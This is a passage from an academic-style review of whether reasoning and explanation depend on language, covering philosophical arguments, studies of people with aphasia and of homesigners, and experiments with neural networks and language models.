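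Roskies objects in *Davidson on Believers* that the argument works only if "the idea of a belief" changes its meaning halfway through. In a demanding sense, having the idea means understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Children pass the usual tests of this at about four. But children of two and three already tell people what they want and where they think a ball is, so they have beliefs before they have the idea in this sense. In a less demanding sense, having the idea means only understanding that things may not be as one thinks they are, and infants seem to understand this before they can talk. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw someone put two toys behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer if the screen came down to reveal one toy rather than two.

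Davidson could reply that the infants were startled rather than surprised, and looking times can't easily show which. Roskies also asks why the two creatures in the analogy have to talk, when they could instead act on an object together. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be *capable* of this kind of exchange. A person who had always lived alone might be capable of it.

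The argument is more plausible for explaining than for believing. Someone who answers "Why do you think it's Norway?" has to treat "Norway" as an answer that could be wrong and needs support. A dog watching a tree perhaps doesn't have to treat what it believes that way. But the argument then depends even more on the premise Davidson couldn't prove, that the idea of being wrong comes from language.

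Davidson discusses an example that counts against his own view. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a creature from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and tries to hammer it, but it stays hard. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he had thoughts about his own beliefs, but objects that Weiss's description assumes what it is supposed to prove. Still, the simplest account of Arthur's behaviour is that he worked out why the metal had stayed hard.

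### Giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons*, starts from the idea that a statement or belief gets its content from its role in reasoning. Wanderer recounts in *Parrots* that Brandom often introduces this idea with a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" when it sees something red. The example raises the question of how the parrot differs from a person who makes the same sounds in the same circumstances.

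Brandom's answer builds on Wilfrid Sellars, an earlier American philosopher. As Brandom explains, Sellars held that to grasp a concept is to master the use of a word, and that a report is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Unlike the parrot, a person who says "that's red" can conclude that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and can defend the report if someone doubts it. Brandom (2018) describes understanding a remark as knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

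The argument about explaining has two premises: to have a reason is to be able to take part in this game, and people play the game in language. So a creature without language can respond to its surroundings, even very skilfully, but can't have a reason for its response. By this argument, the geolocation program that outputs "Japan" would be like a well-trained parrot, with no reason for its answer.

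Even if content comes from reasoning, it is not clear that the reasoning has to be in words. A chess player who rejects a move because it would lose her queen is treating that loss as a reason against the move, and she may not say anything, even to herself. Brandom could answer that without other people to hold her to account, her reasoning would be mere habit, neither right nor wrong. That is a good argument that reasoning requires a community with standards, but a weaker argument that it requires language, because people can also correct each other by frowning or by putting a piece back.

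A chatbot does much better than the parrot, since it can draw conclusions from its statements and defend them when challenged. It is less clear whether it is *committed* to them. GPT-5.2, for example, didn't keep to the principle it had stated in the driving dilemma. People break their principles too, but others can hold them to what they said.

### Reasons for an audience

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also treat reasons as social, but their claim is about psychology and evolution. They argue that people reach most conclusions by intuition and look for reasons mainly to justify themselves or persuade others. Both require an audience that understands reasons. If they are right, a species without language would have little use for producing reasons and probably wouldn't have evolved the ability.

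This would help explain the stocking experiment. A reason meant to satisfy an interviewer has to be plausible, and the shoppers' reasons were. Chatbots trained on human ratings are in a similar position.

But knowing what an ability is for doesn't tell us what it requires. Fedorenko and colleagues make a related point about language, that a trait can evolve for one purpose and later serve another. The argument also applies better to justifying a choice than to explaining an event. For example, a sailor alone at sea whose engine stops will try to find out why, even though there is nobody to persuade.

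### Guesses that people can criticise

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then try to refute them. He compared an amoeba, which may die if it acts on a wrong guess, with Einstein, who could state his guess, expose it to criticism, and survive if it was wrong. Other people can examine a stated theory, and its author can return to it the next day as if somebody else had written it.

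The physicist David Deutsch, who has developed Popper's ideas, gives explanation an even larger role. In an interview with Nautilus, he says that evolution can create knowledge only of things that affected whether some gene spread, so living things in general can't know about quasars. Explanatory knowledge, he says, has no such limit. He uses the word "people" for any beings, on Earth or elsewhere, that can create new explanations.

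Deutsch doesn't mention language in the interview, so the connection has to come from Popper. If good explanations come from criticism, and criticism requires a stated guess, then good explanations depend on language. But a guess doesn't have to be put into words to be criticised. An engineer can criticise a drawing of a bridge, and Arthur gave up his first approach to the metal without stating anything. A guess must also exist before anyone can state it, so the argument can't show that forming one takes language. It better supports the claim that language helps people *improve* explanations, especially when the critics live far away or haven't been born yet.

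### Concepts nobody could invent alone

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, make the case for language during learning. Their argument comes to this:

1. Human-like intelligence depends on a large stock of abstract concepts, such as exact numbers.
2. Hardly anyone could invent these concepts alone.
3. A person who learns a language picks up thousands of them ready-made.

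So language may make this kind of intelligence possible. Almost any child can learn to count, though very few people could have invented a system of number words. Once she knows the word "seven", she can tell seven stones from eight, remember the number overnight, and use it to explain things, such as why a box with one stone too many won't close. Lupyan et al. describe vocabulary as a compressed model of the world that many generations have worked on.

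Other evidence comes from experiments on people with typical language abilities. Given the same experience with a set of things, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names. They find it harder to learn rules or attend to one property at a time while doing a task that interferes with their use of language. These results show that language helps, but they don't rule out that the same people could have learned the categories more slowly without it.

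Fedorenko and colleagues argue from brain scans that the language network is largely inactive while adults do mathematics or logic. Lupyan et al. reply that the brain may come to handle grammar and speech sounds in specialised areas as people become expert in them, while the rest of thought goes on using concepts it got from language. If so, the network's inactivity in adults doesn't prove that their mathematical and logical thinking developed without language.

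A harder problem is that somebody had to have each concept before there was a word for it. Lupyan et al. can answer that no single person invented the number system, because each generation added a little to what it inherited. That seems right, but it turns the argument into one about culture, with language as the main way of passing culture on. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that symbols don't have to be words. A person can reduce a group of nine objects to the word "nine" or the figure "9", and an abacus might serve the same purpose for someone who knew neither.

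### A language that nobody speaks

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor agreed that thinking requires a language. He thought this language was an internal code, in which symbols combine according to rules, rather than English or any other language people speak.

His argument begins with how children learn words. To learn what "bracket" means, a child has to guess what it applies to and check the guess. She can't make the guess in English, because she is still learning English, so she must already think in another medium. Ambiguity also suggests that we don't think in English. Someone who says "I saw the man with the telescope" knows who had the telescope, though the sentence can be read either way. Fedorenko and colleagues note that thoughts don't seem ambiguous in the way sentences are, which is hard to explain if thoughts are sentences.

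Roskies uses Fodor's view against Davidson. Even if beliefs need a language-like structure, an animal could have that structure in its head without ever communicating. The mechanic's explanation would then be in a language in some sense, but a stroke that took away her English would not affect it.

But the argument from word learning seems to have an implausible consequence. If a child can learn a word only by matching it to something she can already think about, she must be able to think about carburettors and prime numbers before anyone mentions them. Lupyan et al. give a more believable account of numbers, in which learning the words gives the child a new way to think. They also observe that language models become systematic only through training on language. A systematic thinker who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". So at least some of the structure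 that Fodor thought came before language could come from language.

### Explaining by showing

People often explain things without words. Suppose the lights in a house keep going out. A tenant switches on the heater and the kettle together, and the lights go out. She resets the fuse and tries each appliance alone, and the lights stay on. A visitor who doesn't speak her language can now see that the lights go out only when both are on, because she has carried out a counterfactual test in front of him.

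A program that could draw might explain its guess about the photograph in the same way. It could circle the yellow line, then show the picture again with a white line and a Swedish flag beside it. The explanation could also be faithful, if making the line white would have changed the program's answer.

Some reasons are hard to convey by showing. Pointing at the line doesn't reveal whether its colour or its position matters, so the explainer may need several contrasting examples. It is also hard to show that something is usually true, or true only under certain conditions. For example, MYCIN withheld tetracycline from children under eight because the drug can stain their teeth. Demonstrating this would mean harming a child, and a drawing of stained teeth wouldn't explain why the rule stops at eight.

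Formulas can express general claims, but whether they are an exception to the hypothesis depends on what counts as language. Fedorenko and colleagues define language as the ability to produce and understand meaningful sequences of words, which excludes algebra. If every system of symbols with rules counts as a language, algebra is included, but the hypothesis becomes a different claim that is much easier to defend. An adult can use a formula to explain something without words, but most people learn what a formula means from a teacher who talks, so it remains unclear whether she could have learned to do so without words.

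### Explanations that nobody hears

*The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning* (Thórisson, 2021) connects explanation with general intelligence without involving spoken language. Thórisson hypothesizes that any system that learns about many kinds of things without a teacher has to generate explanations. These explanations are for the learner itself, which may never share them with anyone.

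The argument starts from a learner in a world far too large to observe completely. When it meets something new, it has to guess what the parts are and how they are related. Many of its guesses will be wrong, and some will conflict. To decide which to keep, it must weigh the evidence for each in light of what it already knows and wants to do. This is abduction, reasoning from what one observes to whatever would best explain it, so general learning requires explaining.

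According to Thórisson, a valid explanation identifies the events and conditions without which things would have turned out differently. Testers apply this standard when they change the yellow line to white. One of his examples is the claim that flamingos are pink because of the plants they eat, which one could check by changing their diet.

Thórisson accepts that this makes a rabbit an explainer of sorts. As it avoids danger and finds its way through a forest, its brain must trace differences in outcome back to their causes. The rabbit can't report these explanations and may not be able to reflect on them. He allows that such explanations need a "language of thought" only in the loosest sense, meaning little more than operating on information according to rules.

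Thórisson considers the objection that a system could learn without reasoning. He replies that any process that uses evidence to choose between guesses does the equivalent of reasoning, however it works inside. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because whatever a successful learner does will count as explaining. But his claim that a general learner must represent causes explicitly and be able to inspect parts of its own knowledge is testable, since a broadly capable learner that did neither would prove him wrong.

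He doubted that the neural networks of 2021 could meet these conditions, partly because they stopped learning when their training ended. The much more capable language models that followed don't clearly refute him, because his hypothesis is about learners without teachers, and these models learned from text that contained many human explanations.

### What the views predict

These views lead to different predictions about machines and about people who have no spoken, written or signed language. Some authors state their predictions, while others leave them implicit.

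| View | People without language | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Someone who never had language has no beliefs, and so no reasons | A machine that has never communicated has no reasons, however well it performs |
| Sellars and Brandom | They respond skilfully but can't have reasons for their responses | A machine has reasons only if it can defend its claims and be held to them |
| Mercier and Sperber | They solve problems but seldom look for reasons to justify themselves | A machine gives reasons if it has an audience to convince, and they will tend to be persuasive |
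| Popper and Deutsch | They form guesses but have trouble improving them with others | A machine can explain if it can set out its guesses and criticise them |
| Lupyan et al. | They lack some abstract concepts, such as exact large numbers | Without language, a machine matches animals but struggles with analogies and with other minds |
| Fodor | They form explanations but can't put them into words | A machine needs a structured internal code, which needn't resemble English |
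| Thórisson | They form explanations, as animals do | A general learner must explain things to itself, with or without words |

Adults who lose language after a stroke can show whether mature thinking still depends on it. Their cases can't refute Lupyan et al.'s view, though, because these adults acquired their concepts while they still had language. Testing that view calls for evidence from people who grew up with little or no language.

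Such evidence is hard to interpret because language also conveys information. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that a child who can't take part in conversation misses much of what other children learn about the world. If she later does badly on a test, she may lack the facts rather than the ability to reason about them. A machine that has never read any text has the same disadvantage. To compare it fairly with a language model, researchers would have to give it the same information in another form, and it is hard to imagine what that form would be for history or law.

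Success can also be misleading evidence of understanding. A person who never runs the heater and the kettle together may have worked out why the lights fail, or may just have learned to avoid that combination. One could test this by replacing the kettle with an equally powerful iron. Someone who understands the problem will switch off the heater before using the iron.

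## Reasoning in people who lost language or never fully acquired it

People with aphasia have lost some or all of their language through brain damage, most often a stroke. In severe cases, they can neither form sentences nor understand them. If people reason in sentences, people with severe aphasia should be unable to reason. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with two men, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the language areas on the left side of the brain (*Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*). Both men scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. For example, they had great difficulty telling who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

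### Finding the rule behind a list of numbers

In the main task, participants see a list of numbers and the list that a hidden rule turns it into. For example, [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7]. They then see a new list, such as [8, 6, 3], and write down what they think it will become. At least three rules fit the example, and each gives a different answer.

| Possible rule | 5, 7 becomes | 8, 6, 3 becomes |
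|---|---|---|
| Copy the last number to the front | 7, 5, 7 | 3, 8, 6, 3 |
| Copy the second number to the front | 7, 5, 7 | 6, 8, 6, 3 |
| Copy the largest number to the front | 7, 5, 7 | 8, 8, 6, 3 |

Participants learn whether their answer is right, then get another list. If they guessed the wrong rule, they have to drop it and look for a better one. Other rules add 2 to every number or remove repeated numbers. The patients worked on paper, and the tester moved on to a new rule after four correct answers in a row.

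S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Kean and colleagues also gave ten rules each to 40 people of similar age without brain damage. Neither patient did significantly worse than this group, but comparing one person with a group can easily miss a moderate deficit, so G.S.'s nearly perfect score is more convincing than the lack of a significant difference.

The men also took a standard matrices test, in which they chose the shape that completes a pattern. S.A., who was 78, got 25 of the 30 problems right, and G.S., who was 50, got 26. Both did better than the great majority of people their age, scoring 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above average, respectively.

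Neither task required the men to state the rule. They applied it to new cases, which showed that they had found it and weren't just remembering earlier answers.

### What healthy brains do during the same tasks

Kean and colleagues also used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to see whether healthy adults use their language areas to reason. The 29 volunteers first read sentences and strings of made-up words so that the researchers could locate each person's language network. The volunteers then did reasoning tasks, each with an easier and a harder version.

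In one task, 23 of them judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. In an easy argument, the statements are that a block isn't yellow if it is large and that it is large, and the conclusion is that it isn't yellow. In a harder one, the first statement is the same, but the second is that the block *is* yellow, and the conclusion is that it isn't large. The language network responded strongly to both kinds, as expected when people read sentences, but no more strongly to the hard arguments than to the easy ones.

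Hard matrices didn't produce a significantly stronger response than easy ones either. Working out a number rule produced a slightly stronger response than applying a rule the volunteers already knew, but reading sentences had an effect more than four times as large. The number rules and matrices mainly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The arguments about blocks engaged a different set of areas.

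The result for these arguments is the least convincing of the three, because comparing hard arguments with easy ones wouldn't reveal any logical work that the language network did equally on both. This objection applies less to the number task, because even while volunteers were working out a rule, their language network responded no more than it did to made-up words. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that functional MRI could miss very brief use of language.

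Scans also can't show whether a brain area is necessary for a task, only whether it is active during it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network is active when healthy people think about the meaning of events without words, but that S.A. and another patient could still do such a task despite extensive damage to that network. Studying such patients can therefore show what people are able to do without language.

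### Causes, hypotheses and other people's beliefs

S.A. had taken part in research for more than three decades by the time of Kean and colleagues' study. In an earlier study, *Science without grammar*, Varley (2002) asked whether people need language to reason as scientists do. She gave S.A. and M.R., another man with severe aphasia, tasks about cause and effect and a task that required them to form, test and revise hypotheses. S.A. did well on all of them, while M.R. managed the causal tasks but did very badly on the hypothesis task.

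S.A. could form and revise hypotheses even though he, like M.R., had lost the ability to use spoken or written sentences. M.R.'s difficulty is therefore more likely to come from some other difference between the two men, such as damage outside the language areas, than from his loss of language.

Other patients can still work out what someone else believes. In a typical test story, a girl puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves the ball to a box. To predict that she will look in the basket, the patient has to understand that her belief is now false. In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) tested a patient called PH, who had lost the grammar of sentences such as "She thinks that the ball is in the basket". Some researchers believe children need to learn this grammar before they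 can understand false beliefs. PH was almost perfect on false belief tests, and also did very well on a wordless test about what one person believes another person believes.

Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who can do mathematics, make plans and find their way around. They report that every kind of thinking tested so far is possible without language. Language doesn't guarantee good reasoning either, since people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language.

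Much of the evidence from aphasia comes from a few people. One man, S.A., took part in Varley's study, the study of events and Kean and colleagues' study. Kean and colleagues explain that such profound aphasia is rare, and that milder cases would prove less because those patients could be reasoning with their remaining language. That is a good reason to test so few people, but any peculiarity of S.A.'s affects several results. He has also had decades to find new ways of solving problems that he might once have solved with words.

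### Group averages and single cases

Studies of larger groups often find that people with aphasia reason worse. Researchers have long disagreed about why. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* recounts that Henry Head, an early researcher on aphasia, thought the condition impaired the use of all kinds of symbols, not just words.

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, tested 60 people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke, 37 with aphasia and 23 without. Participants were asked to arrange pictures to form a story, for example about people cooking a meal. The average score was 34.8% for those with aphasia and 60.8% for those without.

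In another test, which requires less reasoning, participants point to whatever is missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad. The two groups averaged 49.0% and 68.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant after Baldo and colleagues adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and amount of brain damage. The groups were also about equally good at matching photographs of faces. Baldo and colleagues conclude that aphasia is associated with a specific difficulty in reasoning rather than a general decline.

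The results don't show that aphasia affects the two picture tests differently, even though the difference between the groups was significant on only one of them. The groups differed by 26 percentage points on one test and 19.5 on the other. By the norms for their ages, more people with aphasia were significantly impaired at spotting what was missing (18.9%) than at ordering the pictures (13.5%).

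Baldo and colleagues also compared card sorting in 46 people with aphasia and 35 without. This test resembles the task with number lists. Participants match cards with coloured shapes to one of four other cards, and the examiner tells them only whether each match is correct. Once they have found the matching rule, the examiner changes it without warning. People with aphasia got through an average of 2.6 out of 6 rules, compared with 4.4 for the others. The seven people with the two types of aphasia that most impair comprehension got through at most one rule.

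Kean and colleagues object that the language areas lie close to areas people use for reasoning, so a stroke can damage both. Baldo and colleagues' patients with aphasia had much more extensive damage than those without, averaging 136 cubic centimetres compared with 32 in the picture study. Baldo and colleagues adjusted statistically for the size of the damage, but not for its location. A stroke that causes aphasia may be more likely to reach the nearby reasoning areas than an equally large stroke that doesn't.

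One person who can reason without language refutes the claim that reasoning *requires* language, even if most people with aphasia reason badly. Similarly, if a storm brings down both the telephone and power lines along most of a street, most houses without phone service will also have no electricity, but a single house with electricity and no phone service proves that electricity doesn't come through the telephone line.

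However, a single patient can't show that language makes no difference to reasoning. S.A. might have solved the puzzles faster before his injury. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language supports reasoning, not that reasoning requires it, so S.A.'s results are consistent with their view.

The single-case argument also depends on the patient having no language. Baldo and colleagues object that patients in such studies have mostly lost grammar and still know many words. This is true of S.A., who couldn't name any pictures aloud but named 24 out of 60 in writing and was good at matching words to pictures. Baldo and colleagues suspect that such patients still have some inner speech. They think it is better to test people with Wernicke's aphasia, who understand little language and can't produce meaningful language.

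But in Baldo and colleagues' own data, one person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70% on ordering the pictures. They describe this as moderately impaired, but it is higher than the average for the patients without aphasia.

S.A. and G.S. are therefore strong evidence that an adult can reason without sentences, and weaker evidence that one can do so without words. But it is hard to see how a few isolated words could have been enough. A person who thinks "seven" and "front" still has to work out which number goes to the front, and that is where a sentence would help.

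### Blocking inner speech

Many people feel that they talk to themselves when they think through a problem. Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a stroke in her left hemisphere, later described a "dramatic silence" inside her head. Baldo and colleagues recount that she could still think in pictures but found it harder to reason.

Researchers can interfere with inner speech in healthy people by having them repeat nonsense syllables or irrelevant words while they solve a problem. Baldo and colleagues report that this makes people worse at several kinds of reasoning, but that tapping a rhythm does much less harm. Because the same person can do a task with and without the interference, differences in brain damage can't explain the result.

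Kean and colleagues point out that repeating syllables may interfere more in such experiments because it is harder than tapping. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the two distractions are equally difficult, and that tapping interferes more than speaking with some other task. Kean and colleagues also argue that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas for hearing and producing speech sounds, which are separate from the language network that handles words and grammar. The experiments may therefore reveal little about whether people reason in sentences.

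Even when blocking speech impairs reasoning, people may only be losing a convenient aid, just as someone who always does sums on paper makes more mistakes doing them mentally. For example, people did badly at finding their way by combining two kinds of spatial information when they had to repeat speech, which suggested that the task depended on language. When other researchers gave a task of this kind to five people with aphasia, they found that language probably helped but was not critical. Similarly, Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus found in 2011 that people who had to repeat speech did worse at a wordless task about beliefs but still did better than chance. They concluded that language helps people keep information in short-term memory.

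The habit of using inner speech also varies from person to person. Baldo and colleagues mention research in which it helped European Americans with wordless problems but could hinder East Asian Americans. Thinking aloud has improved older adults' scores on matrix problems, which is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's view that it may slow people down but doesn't change the course of their thinking. If speaking helps someone remember intermediate results, a spoken report of their reasoning may also be part of what makes it succeed, much like a model's chain of thought.

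### Chelsea

Kean and colleagues say their results don't show whether a child could learn to reason without language. The case of a woman known by the pseudonym Chelsea comes closer to testing this. She was born with severe to profound hearing loss, which went untreated as she grew up in a rural area. Her family communicated with her by pointing, gesturing and miming. Baldo and colleagues report that she did household chores and looked after her younger siblings. At 32 she got hearing aids and began lessons in English and signing.

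Chelsea learned many words but very little grammar. Her typical sentences included "Two boy stand the play yard play" and "They are buy the grapes". She took several tests repeatedly between the ages of 32 and 41. She scored in the average to high average range at spotting what was missing from drawings, copying patterns with coloured blocks and putting jigsaws together. But she always scored in the impaired range at arranging pictures into a story, although she solved the first item and finished the others with time to spare.

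She showed the same split on a matrices test. She solved every item that only required continuing a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that required working out how the shapes were related. Her parents and two of her sisters scored in the normal range on a harder version of the test. S.A. and G.S. did very well on a similar test, so having had language while growing up might explain the difference.

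But Chelsea had also never been to school. Baldo and colleagues doubt that this explains her results, because a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores. They add that her mother left school after sixth grade and still did well. This argument has some force, but schooling needn't affect every test equally. Chelsea may have copied patterns and put things together all her life without ever seeing a comic strip, and she would have had to learn that a row of pictures tells a story in order. Another test required her to write symbols quickly with a pencil, which she wasn't used to. Her scores rose from impaired to average over the years, so at least one of her early failures was due to inexperience.

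Six years of school are also very different from none, and besides lessons, Chelsea missed everyday practice in explaining. She couldn't ask her parents why something had happened, listen to a story or hear two people disagree, as most children do every day. Her case is consistent with the view that reasoning develops through language, but it can't separate the effect of words and grammar from the effect of everything people use them for.

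### Numbers and false beliefs without a shared language

Other deaf adults have grown up with only homesign, a system of gestures that a deaf person develops to communicate with hearing relatives. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied homesigners in Nicaragua who had no words for numbers. They could show with their fingers how many things were in a very small set, but for sets of more than about three, their answers were often only approximately right. Lupyan et al. emphasise that this happened even though the homesigners lived in a society where people count.

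This is some of the best evidence that language can supply a concept people rarely develop alone. Homesigners could see hearing people handle exact amounts, but that was apparently not enough. However, most children learn number words by repeatedly reciting them and counting things, so the homesigners missed the practice as well as the words. Difficulty with exact numbers also doesn't imply difficulty with reasoning in general. A person can work out that a shelf collapsed because it held too many books without knowing whether there were thirty or thirty-one.

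Homesigners' difficulty with false beliefs is more relevant to explaining. Lupyan et al. cite a 2017 study by Gagne and Coppola, who found that deaf adult homesigners had not developed an understanding of false beliefs just from watching other people interact. Someone who doesn't understand that a belief can be false can see a girl look for her ball in an empty basket, but can't explain that she is looking there because she *thinks* the ball is there.

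PH, who lost his grammar as an adult, could still reason about false beliefs. Lupyan et al. suggest that language may help people develop an understanding of other minds without being necessary for using it later. People mostly learn what others are thinking by being told. If so, the homesigners may have lacked information about other people's thoughts rather than a sentence structure for thinking about them. Siegal (2001) adds in *Mind over grammar* that studies of deaf children show that knowing grammar isn't enough for this reasoning. A child may know how to build sentences about thoughts but have had too few conversations about them to reason this way.

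Fedorenko and colleagues accept that growing up without language harms many mental abilities and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they stress that such people can still learn mathematics, understand how things are related and follow chains of causes. They think language and reasoning normally develop side by side, and add that by about age four, the brain areas for language are already separate from those for reasoning. This separation makes it less likely that young children reason in sentences, though the children studied have already been learning from other people's sentences for years.

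Learning a symbol can also make a relation easier to notice. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which children or other primates learned a word or symbol for "same" and then succeeded at certain problems about relations. In other studies, calling a larger object "daddy" and a smaller one "baby" drew children's attention to size. As with named categories, these results show that labels help but don't show that they are necessary.

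### Solving a problem and looking for its cause

Apes, crows, elephants and octopuses can solve difficult problems, apparently without language. Fedorenko and colleagues take this as further evidence that complex thought doesn't need language. But an animal can find a solution without wondering why it works or why an earlier attempt failed.

In *Do Chimpanzees Seek Explanations?* (2001), Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii looked for such curiosity. They taught chimpanzees and young children to stand blocks upright, then occasionally gave them one that would not stand. In one experiment, this block looked just like the others. Many of the children examined it, for example by looking at its underside or feeling it, but the chimpanzees did not.

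This could mean that the chimpanzees weren't looking for a cause, or that they don't look for causes by turning things over. The children had language and the chimpanzees didn't, but the two species differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't show whether language matters. The same test with people like G.S. would be more informative. It requires no words, and if a man with severe aphasia turned the block over to find out what was wrong with it, he would be looking for an explanation.

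The number task comes fairly close to this. A participant has to think of a rule that fits the examples, use it to make a prediction, and drop it if the prediction fails, which is how Popper thought knowledge grows. But a researcher made up the rule, so once a participant has found that the last number goes to the front, there is no further reason why it does. A mechanic who notices that a car rattles only at high speed has also found a rule, but she still has to find the loose bracket that causes the rattle. S.A.'s success on Varley's causal tasks is important because it suggests that he could also reason about the causes behind a pattern.

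Kean and colleagues also sometimes invited the two men to draw the rules they had found. G.S. drew a rule for reversing a list and another for writing each number's position after it, so that 7, 4 would become 7, 1, 4, 2. These drawings didn't count towards his score, and two examples can't show how well he could explain rules in general. But a drawing of a rule that covers any list, not just the one on the page, is a simple explanation, and he produced it despite having almost no grammar.

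## Machines that solve problems with and without language

Raising a child without language as an experiment would be unethical, but researchers can control exactly what a neural network learns from. Lupyan et al. therefore propose a more direct test of whether human-like intelligence needs language. Researchers would train some networks on language and others only on data without any, then give both the same tasks in a form that requires no words. If the networks without language did just as well, language would not be necessary. Lupyan et al. expect those networks to struggle with analogies, understanding other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

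Nobody seems to have run this test cleanly. Researchers could use transformers for both networks, since transformers can learn from images as well as text. But existing networks differ in almost everything else. A large language model has billions of parameters, is trained on far more text than any person could read, and is meant to do nearly anything. A network that learns without text usually has one job, such as playing chess, and is often much smaller. If the language model does better on a puzzle, the reason could be its size, the amount of data or the variety of its training rather than language.

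The success of language models shows that a large enough network can acquire many abilities from text. It doesn't show that text is necessary, since the network might have acquired the same abilities from another source.

### Finding the odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran a small version of the comparison. They trained agents (here, networks that act in a simulated world and learn from rewards), some with explanations and others without.

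Each agent was in a room with four objects and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. Suppose one object is green and three are purple, while two are pentagons and two are triangles. An agent that looks at only three objects may see a single triangle and wrongly pick it, so it has to compare all four.

A program wrote the explanations. They described the object in front of the agent before it chose, and afterwards named the feature that made the choice right or wrong. During training, the agent had to predict these sentences as an extra task, rather than receiving them as input. It had no explanations in the final test.

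Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both a flat world and a three-dimensional one. Agents trained without explanations learned part of the task in the flat world, where they relied on colour and position. In the three-dimensional world they did little better than chance.

In another experiment, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the reward didn't indicate which feature mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, while those that had learned to predict explanations about one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. Learning to give a certain reason had changed how the agents chose, and training a language model's explanations can also change how it makes choices.

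Lampinen and colleagues also gave agents a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. In each round only one of these features counted, and the agent had to find out which. It could make an object unique in colour, pick it up, and see whether it got a reward. After three such trials, the agent faced a fourth without the wand, worth ten times as much. Agents trained with explanations learned to run their own counterfactual tests in this way, and the others did not.

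It isn't clear that language made the difference. The explanations named the feature that mattered, so the agents that learned from them had more useful information. Lampinen and colleagues did show that reconstructing the whole scene, which gave agents far more detail, was no substitute for the explanations, and that irrelevant explanations had no benefit. A fairer comparison would give the other agents a wordless signal with the same content, such as a different light for each feature. Lampinen and colleagues think such signals could probably serve the same purpose, and say explanations aren't strictly necessary for learning. Their agents also started out knowing no language, so to them the word "texture" was an arbitrary code.

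In later work, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) tested language models on a text version of the task. The models could extend what they had learned to a new feature if they had explanations or wrote out their reasoning, and they succeeded more reliably with both. But these models had already learned from text, so their results can't show what a network could do without that training.

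### Small networks and grid puzzles

The ARC puzzles are closer to a test without words. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, much as S.A. and G.S. had to find the rule behind lists of numbers.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network for such puzzles that has 27 million parameters and was trained on only 1,000 examples. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that this network scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reached 45% with the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler network with 7 million parameters. It scored 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

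*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains how the Tiny Recursive Model works. It keeps a draft answer $y$ and a list of working numbers $z$. Given the puzzle $x$, it updates the working numbers several times and then uses them to update the draft:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{($n$ times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z).$$

It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, using the same small network $f$ for both jobs. The earlier model used two networks that updated at different speeds, an idea based on the brain. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that its success came mostly from the repetition.

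When the Tiny Recursive Model appeared, it scored higher than most language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Language models have since scored much higher than it did.

A score of 45% shows that a network can solve many of these puzzles without learning any language. Language models' current lead fits the prediction that such networks will struggle with analogies, but it could also be due to the enormous difference in size. The language models that lost to the Tiny Recursive Model had also been trained on a great deal of text, so language alone can't account for the later scores.

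The Tiny Recursive Model can't state the rule it has found. A researcher could print its draft after each round, but each draft shows only the answer to one puzzle. When G.S. drew the rule for reversing a list, his drawing applied to other lists as well.

### Concepts shared between languages

Even a network trained on text may not reason in any particular language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features were active each time, including features for smallness and for opposites, while other features tracked which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. However, the shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to words in the other languages.

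These results suggest that the model works partly with concepts that aren't specific to one language. But it learned those concepts from text, so the results don't show that it could have formed them without language.

### Reasoning without writing the words

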